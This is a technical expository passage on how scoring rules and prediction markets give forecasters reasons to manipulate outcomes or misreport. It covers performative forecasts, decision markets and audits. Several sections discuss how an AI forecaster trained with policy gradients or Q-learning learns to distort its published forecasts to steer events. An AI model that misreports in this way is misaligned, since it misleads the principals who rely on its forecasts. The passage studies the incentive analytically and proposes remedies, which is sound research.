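In a market scoring rule, a charge for the bad outcome has no effect, because each trader is paid the difference between two scores. If a trader moves the forecast from r to p under the quadratic score with a charge of 2, the payment if the event happens is

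[−(1 − p)² − 2] − [−(1 − r)² − 2],

and the two charges cancel. The trader receives 2(p − r) more if the event happens than if it does not. Anyone who raises the forecast of a disaster therefore has a stake in the disaster. Under the LMSR, this stake is the number of one-dollar shares the trader has bought.

The principal could offset it by paying each trader a separate bonus of 2(1 − r) if the event does not happen. An earlier trader has already set r, so a trader who trades only once cannot affect her own bonus, and the bonus is never smaller than her stake. But these bonuses do not cancel from one trade to the next. If 100 people each trade once while the forecast stays near 0.5, the principal owes about 100 in bonuses when the event does not happen, compared with the 0.25 that an ordinary quadratic market can lose.

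Shi, Conitzer and Guo prove that with n agents, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that is not aligned. The principal cannot tell which agents could do harm, so she has to give every one of them a reason not to. She could reduce all the payments to fit a budget, but this would also reduce the reward for collecting information.

### Two voters betting on their own vote

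Chakraborty and Das study an ordinary market that a principal runs among people who decide the outcome. Alice and Bob each have a private opinion, 0 or 1, for example on whether a project deserves funding. The market opens at 0.5. Alice trades first, and Bob may or may not trade after her. They then vote 0 or 1 at the same time, and the market settles on the average vote, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Anyone who has traded casts the vote that pays best, while Bob votes for what he believes if he has not traded.

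Suppose the market uses the quadratic score and Alice raises the forecast to p. Her best vote is then 1. If Bob trades, he can also vote 1, which makes the average 1, and move the forecast to 1 for a profit of (1 − p)². Or he can vote 0, which makes the average 0.5, and move the forecast back to 0.5 for a profit of (p − 0.5)². He profits more from whichever average is further from p, so he votes 1 as long as p is no higher than 0.75.

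If Alice is sure that Bob will trade, she stops at 0.75. Both vote 1, and she earns 0.1875 while he earns 0.0625. If she went to 0.8, he would vote against her and she would lose 0.09. Under the logarithmic score, the highest forecast at which Bob still votes with her is 0.8.

Chakraborty and Das call this a collusive equilibrium, although Alice and Bob never have to speak to each other. If Bob trades, his vote follows Alice's forecast, whatever his own opinion. He might not trade, so Alice chooses 0.75 or 0.25 according to which opinion she thinks he is more likely to hold.

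The other kind of equilibrium occurs when Bob is unlikely to trade. Alice then sets the forecast to the average vote she expects. If she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Bob's opinion is 1 and a 2 percent chance that he will trade, she sets it to about 0.87. This is a genuine estimate, from which others can usually work out her opinion. But with the same belief about Bob's opinion, she prefers collusion once his chance of trading exceeds about 5 percent.

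When Bob trades, the final forecast matches the result perfectly in both equilibria, so a principal who judged the market only by its accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though the bets had decided the vote. The model is deliberately extreme. Each voter has half the power over the outcome, which nobody has in a large election, and the traders care only about profit, which is true of few committee members.

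### Markets inside companies

Companies have used prediction markets to forecast product releases, and some of the traders may be working on those releases. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen derived how much traders manipulate the outcome in equilibrium and how this affects prices.

The more shares a trader holds, the more reason she has to change the outcome. Suppose an employee holds x shares that each pay one dollar if the product is late. Raising the probability of a delay by e costs her ce²/2 dollars in effort and risk, where c measures how hard it is to cause a delay without getting caught. It also raises her expected payout by xe dollars, so her best choice is e = x/c. With 50 shares and c at 1,000, she raises the probability of a delay by 5 percentage points. Her expected net gain from doing so is only $1.25,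 but a delay might cost the company millions.

An employee who would also lose a $200 bonus if the product were late has no reason to delay it to profit from 50 shares. Her bonus works like the outcome charge in an aligned scoring rule, and the company already pays it. This works only while the bonus exceeds the payout on her shares, which is a good reason to keep such markets small.

### Defences outside the scoring rule

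Polymarket's switch to an average price is the best-documented defence, and it had very little downside for traders. A temperature contract could use the median of three sensors at different sites, so that heating one of them would rarely change the result. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, approved Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its Nasdaq-100 share index in April 2026. According to Dai and colleagues, these options settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction, which pools so many orders that a single trader would struggle to move the prices. But a better settlement source protects only the measurement, and cannot stop an employee from delaying a product or an official from changing a decision.

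Position limits reduce the reward for manipulation of either kind. They have to cap the possible payout rather than the stake, since $119 was enough to win more than $21,000 in Paris. They also have to apply to each person rather than each account, which is difficult when traders are anonymous. Dai and colleagues could not tell whether several accounts belonged to one person.

An LMSR limits how much a trader can earn by changing the outcome. Someone who moves the forecast from r to 1 and then makes the event happen earns b log(1/r), which is about $520 when b is $100 and the starting forecast is 1 in 180. A smaller b would reduce this profit, but it would also discourage honest traders. On Polymarket, where traders bet against one another, the possible profit depends on how much the others are willing to stake.

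Excluding people who can influence the event has a similar drawback. A company can bar a project team from betting on its own deadline, but the team probably knows more about it than anyone else. Exclusion would hardly work in the Bitcoin case, because anyone with enough money can move the price.

The law can make manipulation riskier. US exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and Dai and colleagues argue that contracts on asset prices raise this concern. The rule puts the burden on the exchange before anyone loses money, but it did not cover the Paris bets, which took place on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange. Météo-France's complaint shows that a country can also pursue the person who tampers, if the police can find them.

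France went further in July 2026, ordering internet providers to block Polymarket as part of its campaign against illegal betting. Lellouche (2026), in *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information*, objects that the block also cuts people off from forecasts that news organisations around the world use. Such a ban protects bettors in one country, but anyone who can still bet from abroad has the same incentive to tamper with a French thermometer.

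## A bank-run forecast that changes the chance of a bank run

A forecaster can also influence an event just by publishing a forecast. If a newspaper publishes an AI model's forecast that a bank will probably suffer a run, some depositors will withdraw their money, which makes the run more likely. Researchers call such a forecast performative. The score alone can give the forecaster a reason to influence the event, even if it has no access to a sensor and no bet on the outcome.

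Let p be the published probability of a bank run and f(p) the true probability once people have read the forecast. If the forecast has no effect, f(p) is the same for every p and an ordinary proper scoring rule works. Otherwise, a forecast is accurate only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p. A forecaster who knows f and publishes any other number does not believe her own forecast, so an honest report has to be a fixed point.

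### When an accurate forecast exists

After the sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, some scholars doubted that social scientists could publish accurate forecasts. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon replied that an accurate public forecast exists if people's reactions to it are continuous and bounded. For a single probability, let f(p) be the chance of a bank run after a forecast of p is published. Since f(p) stays between 0 and 1, its curve starts on or above the diagonal f(p) = p and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several variables. Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to suppliers who react to a published price forecast,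 and Simon applied it to voters who react to polls.

If the probability of an outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no accurate forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents a surge, and without it a surge always comes. Any forecast above one half is therefore followed by few cases, and any other forecast is followed by many. If the government instead ordered distancing with probability p when the forecast was p, the true probability of a surge would be 1 − p, and a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate.

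An accurate public forecast is also less certain to exist in richer models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Even when an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every reaction to the forecast, including how far people will believe it.

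There can also be several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give this function for a bank run:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Published forecast | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.6 | 0.718 | 0.9 | 0.946 |

The newspaper would be right if it published 10, 60 or 90 percent. More than one forecast can be right because depositors tend to do what they expect other depositors to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and contrasts them with "hermits", such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. If everybody is a hermit, f slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once.

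### Why the best report is not accurate

Suppose f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, so that raising the forecast by 10 points raises the true probability by 2.5 points. The only fixed point is 0.6. The expected quadratic loss has the same two parts as in the rain example, but the first part now depends on the report:

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

| Report | True probability | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from error | Total loss |
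|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6000 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.2373 | 0.0014 | 0.2388 |
| 0.70 | 0.6250 | 0.2344 | 0.0056 | 0.2400 |

The forecaster does best by reporting 0.65, which makes the event slightly easier to predict but introduces a small error. Her gain is very small, yet an expert who only maximises her score will still report 0.65.

Stronger influence makes the distortion extreme. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the fixed point is again 0.6, but the best report is 1. Reporting 1 makes the true probability 0.8 and gives an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for reporting 0.6.

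The convex curve G, the expected score of an honest forecaster, explains the pull. A report of p earns the height, at f(p), of the tangent to G at p. Raising p therefore has two effects on the score. It changes the accuracy of the report, and it moves the event along the tangent, whose slope is G′(p). The two effects balance when

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p) / G″(p).

Here f′(p) is the forecaster's influence, G′(p) is her stake in the event, as in the power-cut example, and G″(p) measures how sharply an error lowers her expected score. In the first example these are 0.25, 0.3 and 2, which gives the error of 0.0375.

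Under the quadratic and logarithmic scores, G slopes up above 0.5 and down below it, so the forecaster gains by making a likely event more likely and an unlikely one less likely. When people react against a forecast, she does this by misreporting in the opposite direction. For example, if f(p) = 0.75 − 0.25p, the fixed point is 0.6, but her best report is about 0.583, which raises the event's probability to 0.604.

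In the bank-run example, the forecaster gets her best quadratic score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability of a run 0.946. Her expected loss is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 if she announces 0.1 or 0.9, either of which would be accurate once announced. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 1 risks an infinite loss, so her best report is about 0.97, which makes the actual probability 0.94.

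A fixed point between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if the right-hand side of the equation is zero there. This requires either that the forecast have no influence at that exact point or that G be flat there, which for the two usual scores happens only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is such a fixed point is zero, whichever smooth, strictly proper score the principal uses. Weak influence makes the error smaller but does not prevent it.

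### How large the error can be

Let L be the steepest slope of f, whether rising or falling. The equation implies that the error p − f(p) is at most L times the largest value of G′/G″. For a yes-or-no event, this bound is 0.5L under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. If L is below 1, f has only one fixed point, and the distance from the best report to that point is at most the same bound divided by 1 − L.

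The choice between the two scores can therefore matter a great deal. When f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 0.82, and the true chance of a run is then 0.71. Under the quadratic score, the best report is 1 and the true chance is 0.8.

Oesterheld and colleagues checked the bounds by simulation, using two outcomes and a linear function from the reported probability to the true one. When the slope was 0.5 or less, some forecasts were as inaccurate as the bounds allow. At higher slopes the largest error shrank, because the true probability follows the report so closely that almost any report is nearly accurate.

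They also generated 1,000 random functions for questions with five outcomes and found the best report under the quadratic score for 948 of them; the other searches ran out of time. The average distance between the report and the truth was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The report's average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. Errors were larger when the fixed point was far from equal probabilities for all five outcomes, and this distance mattered somewhat more than the strength of the influence.

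These figures show that large errors are possible, but not that they are common in practice. In the simulation, a confident forecast of any outcome shifts the true probabilities to random values, a far stronger effect than most published forecasts have.

### Special rules for two outcomes

The principal can tighten the bound by choosing a score that makes G′/G″ small everywhere. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K at every probability, and the error is at most L/K. The principal can then bring the report as close to the truth as she likes by making K large enough.

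The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. To keep the error below 0.01 when L is 0.5, K has to be 50. The score then penalizes an error of a given size about 4,200 times as heavily at a probability of two thirds as at one half. A principal who paid a human expert a few cents for precision near one half would have to pay hundreds of dollars for it near two thirds. An AI model trained on such a score might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

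With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L. Forecasts with three outcomes form a triangle, and G is a curved surface above it. Honest forecasts on the same contour line of G earn equal scores, so a forecaster loses little by shifting her report a short way along a contour. If that shift moves the true probabilities uphill on G, she gains from it. With two outcomes, forecasts lie on a line, so she has no contour to move along.

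The theorem means that a principal who asks about several outcomes cannot rely on the choice of score alone. It does not show that large errors are unavoidable. When influence is weak, the proof establishes a minimum error of only about 0.013 times L.

### Training and markets that reach a fixed point

A forecaster misreports because she takes account of how her forecast changes the event. Some training methods never reward this. Suppose that developers publish a model's forecast, observe the outcome, and then adjust the model in the direction that would have improved its score on that outcome. The adjustment treats the outcome as given. On average it is proportional to

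G″(p)(f(p) − p),

which is zero only at a fixed point. The missing term is f′(p)G′(p), the gain from moving the event. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this omission as a stop-gradient, after a programming command that tells a learning algorithm to ignore one route by which a change could improve the result.

Repeated retraining has a similar effect. If developers fit each new forecast to the events that followed the last one, each forecast equals f applied to the previous forecast. With f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p and a first forecast of 0, the next forecasts are 0.45, 0.563 and 0.591, and they approach 0.6. The forecasts converge in this way when L is below 1. If people react strongly against forecasts, the forecasts can instead alternate between two wrong numbers, though smaller adjustments can prevent this.

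Treutlein and Hudson warn that other common methods restore the incentive to influence. Policy gradients and Q-learning, two kinds of reinforcement learning, try various reports and favour those that scored highest. In the first example this leads to a report of 0.65, because that report's higher score includes its effect on the event. Developers can also restore the incentive by accident if they try many versions of a training procedure and keep the one with the highest total score.

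A learning algorithm's shortfall is how much more it would have scored on the same events by reporting the true probability f(p) each time. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under some conditions on the score and on f, the average shortfall tends to zero exactly when the average error does. An algorithm whose average error tends to zero may still move between several fixed points instead of settling on one forecast.

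Markets can help because they divide influence among traders. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, each trader submits one forecast, and the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' capital. This multiplies the bound on each trader's error by her share of the capital. If L is 0.5 and a trader supplies 1 percent of the capital, her forecast under the quadratic score differs from the truth by at most 0.0025. If every trader is small, the published average is also close to a fixed point, but one very large trader can make the average wrong.

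The model assumes that everyone knows f, trades once and has no private information. In Hanson's market scoring rules, by contrast, the latest trade alone sets the displayed forecast, so a trader who expects to trade last has all the influence, however little capital she has.

### An accurate forecast of a bad outcome

A fixed point gives the principal an accurate forecast, but not necessarily a good result. For the bank, 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate and earn the same quadratic score of −0.09, so an honest forecaster who can choose between them has no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open. The fixed point at 0.6 earns only −0.24. Because G is convex, a fixed point between two others always scores worse than at least one of them.

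When training ignores the forecast's effect, the first published forecast determines which fixed point retraining reaches, regardless of that fixed point's score. Retraining lowers a first forecast of 0.5 step by step to 0.1, and raises a first forecast of 0.7 to 0.9. A forecast of 0.6 is a tipping point, which retraining reaches only if it starts there.

The principal could try the remedy from the power-cut example and charge the forecaster 2 if the run happens. The fixed point at 0.1 then scores −0.29 and the one at 0.9 scores −1.89, so she has a strong reason to keep the bank open. But the charge also gives her a reason to understate the danger. Her best report is now about 0.017, at which the true probability of a run is 0.081. That report makes the bank about as safe as a forecast can, but it is only about a fifth of the true probability.

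Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a forecaster that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. The principal would need to know a good deal about f to be sure of this. Treutlein and Hudson consider it safest to ask only about things the forecast cannot influence.

### Auditing the forecaster

Principals can sometimes investigate a forecaster as well as score her. For example, if a financial institution publishes a misleading figure, a court can order it to hand over its internal documents. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds such an audit to the model.

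Let b be the probability of the event if the forecast had no influence. In Chan's "drift" model, the truth moves part of the way from b towards the forecast:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b.

Here α lies between 0 and 1. The earlier examples 0.45 + 0.25p and 0.3 + 0.5p have this form, with b at 0.6 and α at 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. Suppose an audit catches a forecaster who reports p with probability (p − b)² and costs her c when it does. If the audit is costly enough relative to her influence, her best report under the quadratic score is

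b + α(2b − 1) / (2c + 2 − 4α),

or the nearest probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With α at 0.5 and no audit, her best report was 1. A cost of 1 lowers it to 0.65, and a cost of 10 to 0.605.

Chan proves that no finite penalty eliminates the distortion under any strictly proper score, unless b is 0, 0.5 or 1. The gain from influence grows in proportion to the exaggeration, but the chance of detection grows with its square, so a very small exaggeration carries almost no risk relative to its gain.

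Chan proposes replacing the score with a flat fee, less a penalty for failed audits. The forecaster's best report is then exactly b. The incentive to report b comes entirely from the audit, which must be more likely to fail the further a report is from b. If auditors could judge that distance reliably, the principal would hardly need the forecast. Chan also acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

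Another difficulty is that b is not always an accurate forecast. It is accurate under drift, where it is the fixed point, but it can be inaccurate under Chan's "reversion" model, in which a confident forecast makes the event less certain. For example, supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win may not bother to vote. If the candidate would win with probability 0.8 without a forecast and the forecaster reports 0.8, the true probability in this model is 0.692. The accurate forecast is about 0.734, but the audit would penalize her for publishing it. The flat fee therefore elicits the probability the event would have had without the forecast's influence, which may not be what readers want to know.

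### Conditioning on what carries the effect

Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting what would happen under each possible response. In their Covid example, no single forecast of a surge is accurate, because the government reacts to it. But a forecaster can say that a surge is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and this pair of forecasts is correct whatever the government does. The UN's climate panel similarly projects future temperatures for several emissions scenarios.

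Conditioning a forecast works if the forecast affects the event only through the condition. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a principal knows only which variables affect which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the event. If a frightening forecast also leads people to stay at home voluntarily, the forecaster must condition on their behaviour as well as on government policy.

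When the condition does block every route from the forecast to the outcome, retraining also becomes easy. The probability of a surge given distancing is the same whatever the newspaper published, so a model fitted to enough past data is accurate for the conditions that occur in the data, and further retraining does not change it. However, the principal gets a probability for each condition instead of a single overall probability. To work out how likely a surge is overall, she still has to predict how the government will react.

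Boeken and colleagues also mention a simpler option from the Covid literature, which is to forecast only a short way ahead, before policy has time to change the numbers. Such short-range forecasts don't help someone planning for next winter.

### Why conditional forecasts still need a different score

Conditioning makes an accurate forecast possible, but ordinary scores may still reward a false one. The principal can score only the forecast for the condition that occurs, and the forecasts may affect which condition occurs. A traffic forecaster could falsely predict a jam on Route A so that drivers take Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. She would then earn a good score for accurately forecasting traffic on Route B, and nobody would find out that she was wrong about Route A. A similar problem arises when a principal uses conditional forecasts to choose an action.

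The impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues goes further, because it concerns the forecast that the principal can check. Suppose an event has probability 0.5 under one condition and 0.1 under another. A perfect forecast under the first condition has an expected quadratic score of −0.25, while an inaccurate forecast of 0.2 under the second has an expected score of −0.10. If people's reactions to accurate forecasts bring about the first condition and their reactions to inaccurate ones bring about the second, the forecaster can get a higher expected score with an inaccurate forecast.

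The theorem covers every score under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can beat a perfect forecast of a hard one. This includes all the usual scoring rules. For any such score, some pattern of reactions makes a false report the forecaster's best choice, even if the forecast has no effect on the event once the condition is known. Such reactions may be rare, and an ordinary score can still work for a principal who knows how people respond.

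### Scoring only the error

The quadratic loss has two parts, and only the part for uncertainty gives the forecaster a reason to make events more predictable. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose to penalize her only for the other part, (p − f(p))². This is the quadratic version of a divergence, and it is zero at every fixed point and positive elsewhere. In the first example, her average penalty would be 0.0014 for reporting 0.65 and zero for reporting 0.6.

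The principal does not know f(p), but she can estimate the divergence if she sees several independent outcomes after the same forecast. If the event happens in a fraction m of n cases, the estimate is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance differences between m and f(p). With two cases, the formula reduces to the product of the two errors. A forecaster who reports p gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens both times, p² if it happens neither time, and −p(1 − p), which is a reward, if it happens once. The average penalty is (p − f(p))².

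For conditional forecasts, the principal makes the same calculation separately for each condition and needs at least two cases of each condition. The method works even if the forecast can still influence the event when the condition holds, as long as an accurate forecast exists.

Two or more cases give the right incentive on average, but the payments are noisy. With 20 cases, chance typically raises or lowers the payment for an honest report of 0.6 by about 0.017, roughly twelve times the average charge for reporting 0.65. A risk-neutral expert would ignore the noise, but a developer who trained a model on these charges would need very many cases before the difference between the two reports showed.

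The method also doesn't determine which fixed point the forecaster will choose. For the bank, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have an expected charge of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by making the run certain, but she doesn't gain by preventing it either. A run on a single bank provides only one outcome, and the principal cannot count other banks as independent cases, because one run can set off another. The method is better suited to forecasts that people publish and react to every day, such as traffic forecasts.

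## Forecasts that decide which action is taken

Principals often want forecasts to help them choose between actions. A principal can ask an expert how likely each action is to succeed and then take the one with the highest forecast. The expert then influences which of his forecasts she can check, like the traffic forecaster who invents a jam on Route A.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, how this can reward bad advice. Suppose action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25, and the expert knows both figures. The principal pays him the logarithmic score for his forecast about the action she takes. If he is honest, she takes action 1 and he expects

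0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 = −0.693.

If he reports 0.2 for action 1 and the truth for action 2, she takes action 2 and he expects

0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie halves her chance of success. It also leaves no trace, because the only forecast she can check is correct.

The usual scores are higher on average for predictable events, so the expert wants the decision maker to take the action whose probability of success is furthest from one half. This does no harm if she is choosing between success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. But he would also prefer an action that fails 95 percent of the time to one that succeeds 90 percent of the time, because his expected score is −0.199 with the first and −0.325 with the second.

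### What no scoring rule can do

Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem extends beyond the logarithmic score. Their theorem, as restated in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), is that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a single expert leads her to the action she would prefer. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" throughout would not change the payments.

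An asymmetric rule can work. With two outcomes, the principal can add a bonus of 1 to the quadratic score whenever the action succeeds. An honest expert then expects a score of p² from an action that succeeds with probability p. This is 0.25 for action 1 and 0.0625 for action 2, so he wants her to take action 1, which is the better one. The bonus works like the charge that stopped the engineer from causing a power cut.

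Even this rule gives him no reason to be honest about the action she rejects. If she is certain to take action 1, an expert who gives action 2 a probability of 0.1 and another who gives it 0.2 expect the same payment from the same report, so no payment can induce them to report differently. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) use this argument to prove that a market can reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken.

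The problem remains when many traders replace the single expert. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which the principal opens one market for each action, takes the action with the best final forecast and cancels the trades in the other markets. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is 1/3.

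If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels his trade, so he earns nothing for a useful warning. If he also moves the wind forecast to zero, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and he expects to earn 1/9 under the quadratic score for correcting the solar forecast.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues propose fixing this by choosing the action partly at random. After seeing the forecasts, the principal takes action a with probability φ(a). She can put nearly all the probability on the action that looks best, but every action must have a positive probability. She then pays the ordinary score for the forecast about the action she took, divided by φ(a).

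Let S(a) be the score the expert expects for his forecast about action a if she takes it. His expected payment is

Σ φ(a) · S(a)/φ(a) = Σ S(a).

The probability of taking each action cancels out, so the forecaster expects the same payment as if the decision maker could take every action and score every forecast. Her decision rule no longer affects his expected payment, so he has no reason to steer her. Each S(a) is highest when his forecast about that action is honest.

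The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example. In both rows the expert tells the truth about action 2.

| Forecast for action 1 | Action with the higher forecast | Expected score if she always takes it | Expected score if she randomises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 1 | −0.693 | −1.255 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.562 | −1.479 |

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant gives more weight to the less likely ones, students will prepare equally for all of them.

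The same method works in a market, where the principal divides each trader's profit or loss by φ(a). Traders don't need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that every action will have a positive probability of being chosen and that the principal will divide by the correct probability.

The drawback is that an action with a 1 percent chance of being chosen needs payments a hundred times as large, because the principal makes them only a hundredth as often. An expected reward of one dollar becomes a 1 percent chance of $100, with a standard deviation of about $10. Reducing the chance to 0.1 percent makes a bad action less likely but raises the payment to $1,000. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk from the principal to a third party.

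The principal's average loss from randomising can be very small. If she takes action 2 one percent of the time, her chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.4975, whereas the expert's lie would have lowered it to 0.25. A small average loss is less reassuring when one of the actions could be disastrous.

### Whether the principal can keep her promise

If the random draw selects action 2, the principal would do better to ignore it and take action 1. Chen and colleagues admit that her promise to follow the draw is "possibly noncredible". An expert who expects her to break it is in the same position as in the original example, where his forecast about action 2 counts only if he can make that action look best.

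Hudson adds that people may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each action, and that a developer who trains an AI model in this way needs more data as those probabilities get smaller. He avoids randomising by scoring several experts against one another.

A promise to randomise is easiest to believe when decisions are small and frequent. A company that shows different web pages to random visitors already randomises, and one bad page costs it little. A government could not credibly promise to start a war with a probability of 1 percent. It could leave war off the list of actions, but then it would have no reliable forecast of a war's consequences. Letting an outsider make the random draw helps only if the principal cannot overrule the result.

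### Shares that pay more for unlikely actions

Most traders are more used to buying shares than to changing a forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run a randomised decision market with shares. A share in action *a* and a given outcome pays 1/φ(a) dollars if the principal takes *a* and that outcome follows. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the buyer gets no refund.

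Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the principal takes action 2, and the market's forecast of the probability that it would succeed is 0.5. A trader who believes the probability is 0.25 moves the forecast there under the LMSR, with b set to one dollar. In the version that pays scores, there is a 99 percent chance that the principal doesn't take action 2 and the trader neither gains nor loses. If the principal does take it, the trader receives $40.55 when it fails and owes $69.31 when it succeeds.

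In the version with shares, he pays 69 cents for about 1.1 "failure" shares. If the principal takes action 2 and it fails, which he thinks has a 0.75 percent chance of happening, the shares pay $109.86. Otherwise he loses his 69 cents. Both versions give him an expected profit of about 13 cents, but with shares he can't lose more than he has already paid, so the principal doesn't have to collect debts. She still has to be able to make the large payments.

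### Giving the adviser a stake in the result

A principal who only wants the right decision doesn't need forecasts for the actions she rejects. If a company gives its adviser 1 percent of its profit, he expects to earn the most by recommending the action with the highest expected profit, and the company can always follow his advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, find that the principal can also reward such an adviser for revealing the expected value of the action he recommends, but very little else.

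She can elicit that value by selling him shares at a rising price. Suppose a share pays one dollar for every million dollars of profit, and the price in dollars always equals the number of shares he has bought so far. If he expects the best action to make 10 million, he buys ten shares for a total of 50 dollars and expects to receive 100, a gain of 50. With an action worth 6 million, he would expect to gain only 18 dollars. He therefore recommends the better action, and the number of shares he buys reveals how much profit he expects.

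Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every payment scheme that makes the right recommendation optimal for the adviser amounts to giving or selling him shares in this way. Such a scheme cannot also give him a strict incentive to be honest about, say, the probability of a loss. If the company paid him extra for predicting losses accurately, he would sometimes recommend an action because its losses were easy to predict.

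This theorem covers advisers who think two actions are almost equally valuable, so that even a tiny reward for accuracy could change which one they recommend. Boeken and colleagues show that the principal can do better if she knows the difference is large. Suppose that her utility and a proper score both run from 0 to 1, and that any two actions differ by more than 0.2 in expected utility. She can then pay the adviser her utility plus a fifth of the score. He can gain at most 0.2 by recommending an action that is easier to predict, and he loses more than that if the action is worse. He therefore does best by recommending the best action and giving an honest forecast of all its possible outcomes.

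The principal also has to assign a number to how good each outcome is. A company can use its profit, but Hudson objects that in many settings people cannot specify what they want precisely enough. He adds that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the principal wants or whether she can report it honestly.

With several advisers, the principal must ensure that none of them can profit from failure, so she cannot let them bet against the project. She also cannot pay them according to how far they move the forecast towards the truth, as a prediction market would. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if any adviser might hold decisive information, a scheme that gives them all strict incentives will also pay some whose information turns out to be useless.

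### An expert who cares about the decision

Experts may also have a personal interest in what the principal decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who plans a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is high enough. A relative of the weather forecaster owns the hall. If the mayor's threshold is 0.4 and the forecaster believes the probability is 0.3, reporting 0.4 lowers his expected quadratic score by only 0.01, so he will lie if the booking is worth more than that to him.

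Boutilier solves this by subtracting the value of the booking from the forecaster's payment whenever the mayor rents the hall. The forecaster then gains nothing from the booking and does best to report 0.3. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for such an expert is an ordinary proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The mayor does not have to reveal her threshold, but she may have to pay a larger fee, because the forecaster might otherwise prefer to say nothing and hope that she rents the hall anyway.

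She also has to know how much he values the booking. If her estimate is 0.01 too low, he may still exaggerate, but by no more than 0.1, because a larger exaggeration would lose him more than 0.01. The exaggeration can change her decision only when his belief is close to her threshold, where she loses little by choosing wrongly.

Wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, she will find out whether it rains. Boutilier's rule depends on this, so it does not solve Othman and Sandholm's problem, in which the decision determines which forecast the decision maker can check.

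### Scoring forecasts of something else

If the principal cannot observe the results of the actions she rejects, she can ask about something related that she will observe in any case. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose using her own private evidence. Suppose a company has tested two products and kept the results secret, and each test gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. An expert who believes that a product will succeed with probability p should expect a favourable test with probability

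(2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3.

This is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.417 when p is 0.25. The company scores the experts on the test results, works out p from their forecasts and launches the better product. The payments do not depend on which product it launches, so the experts have no reason to influence the choice.

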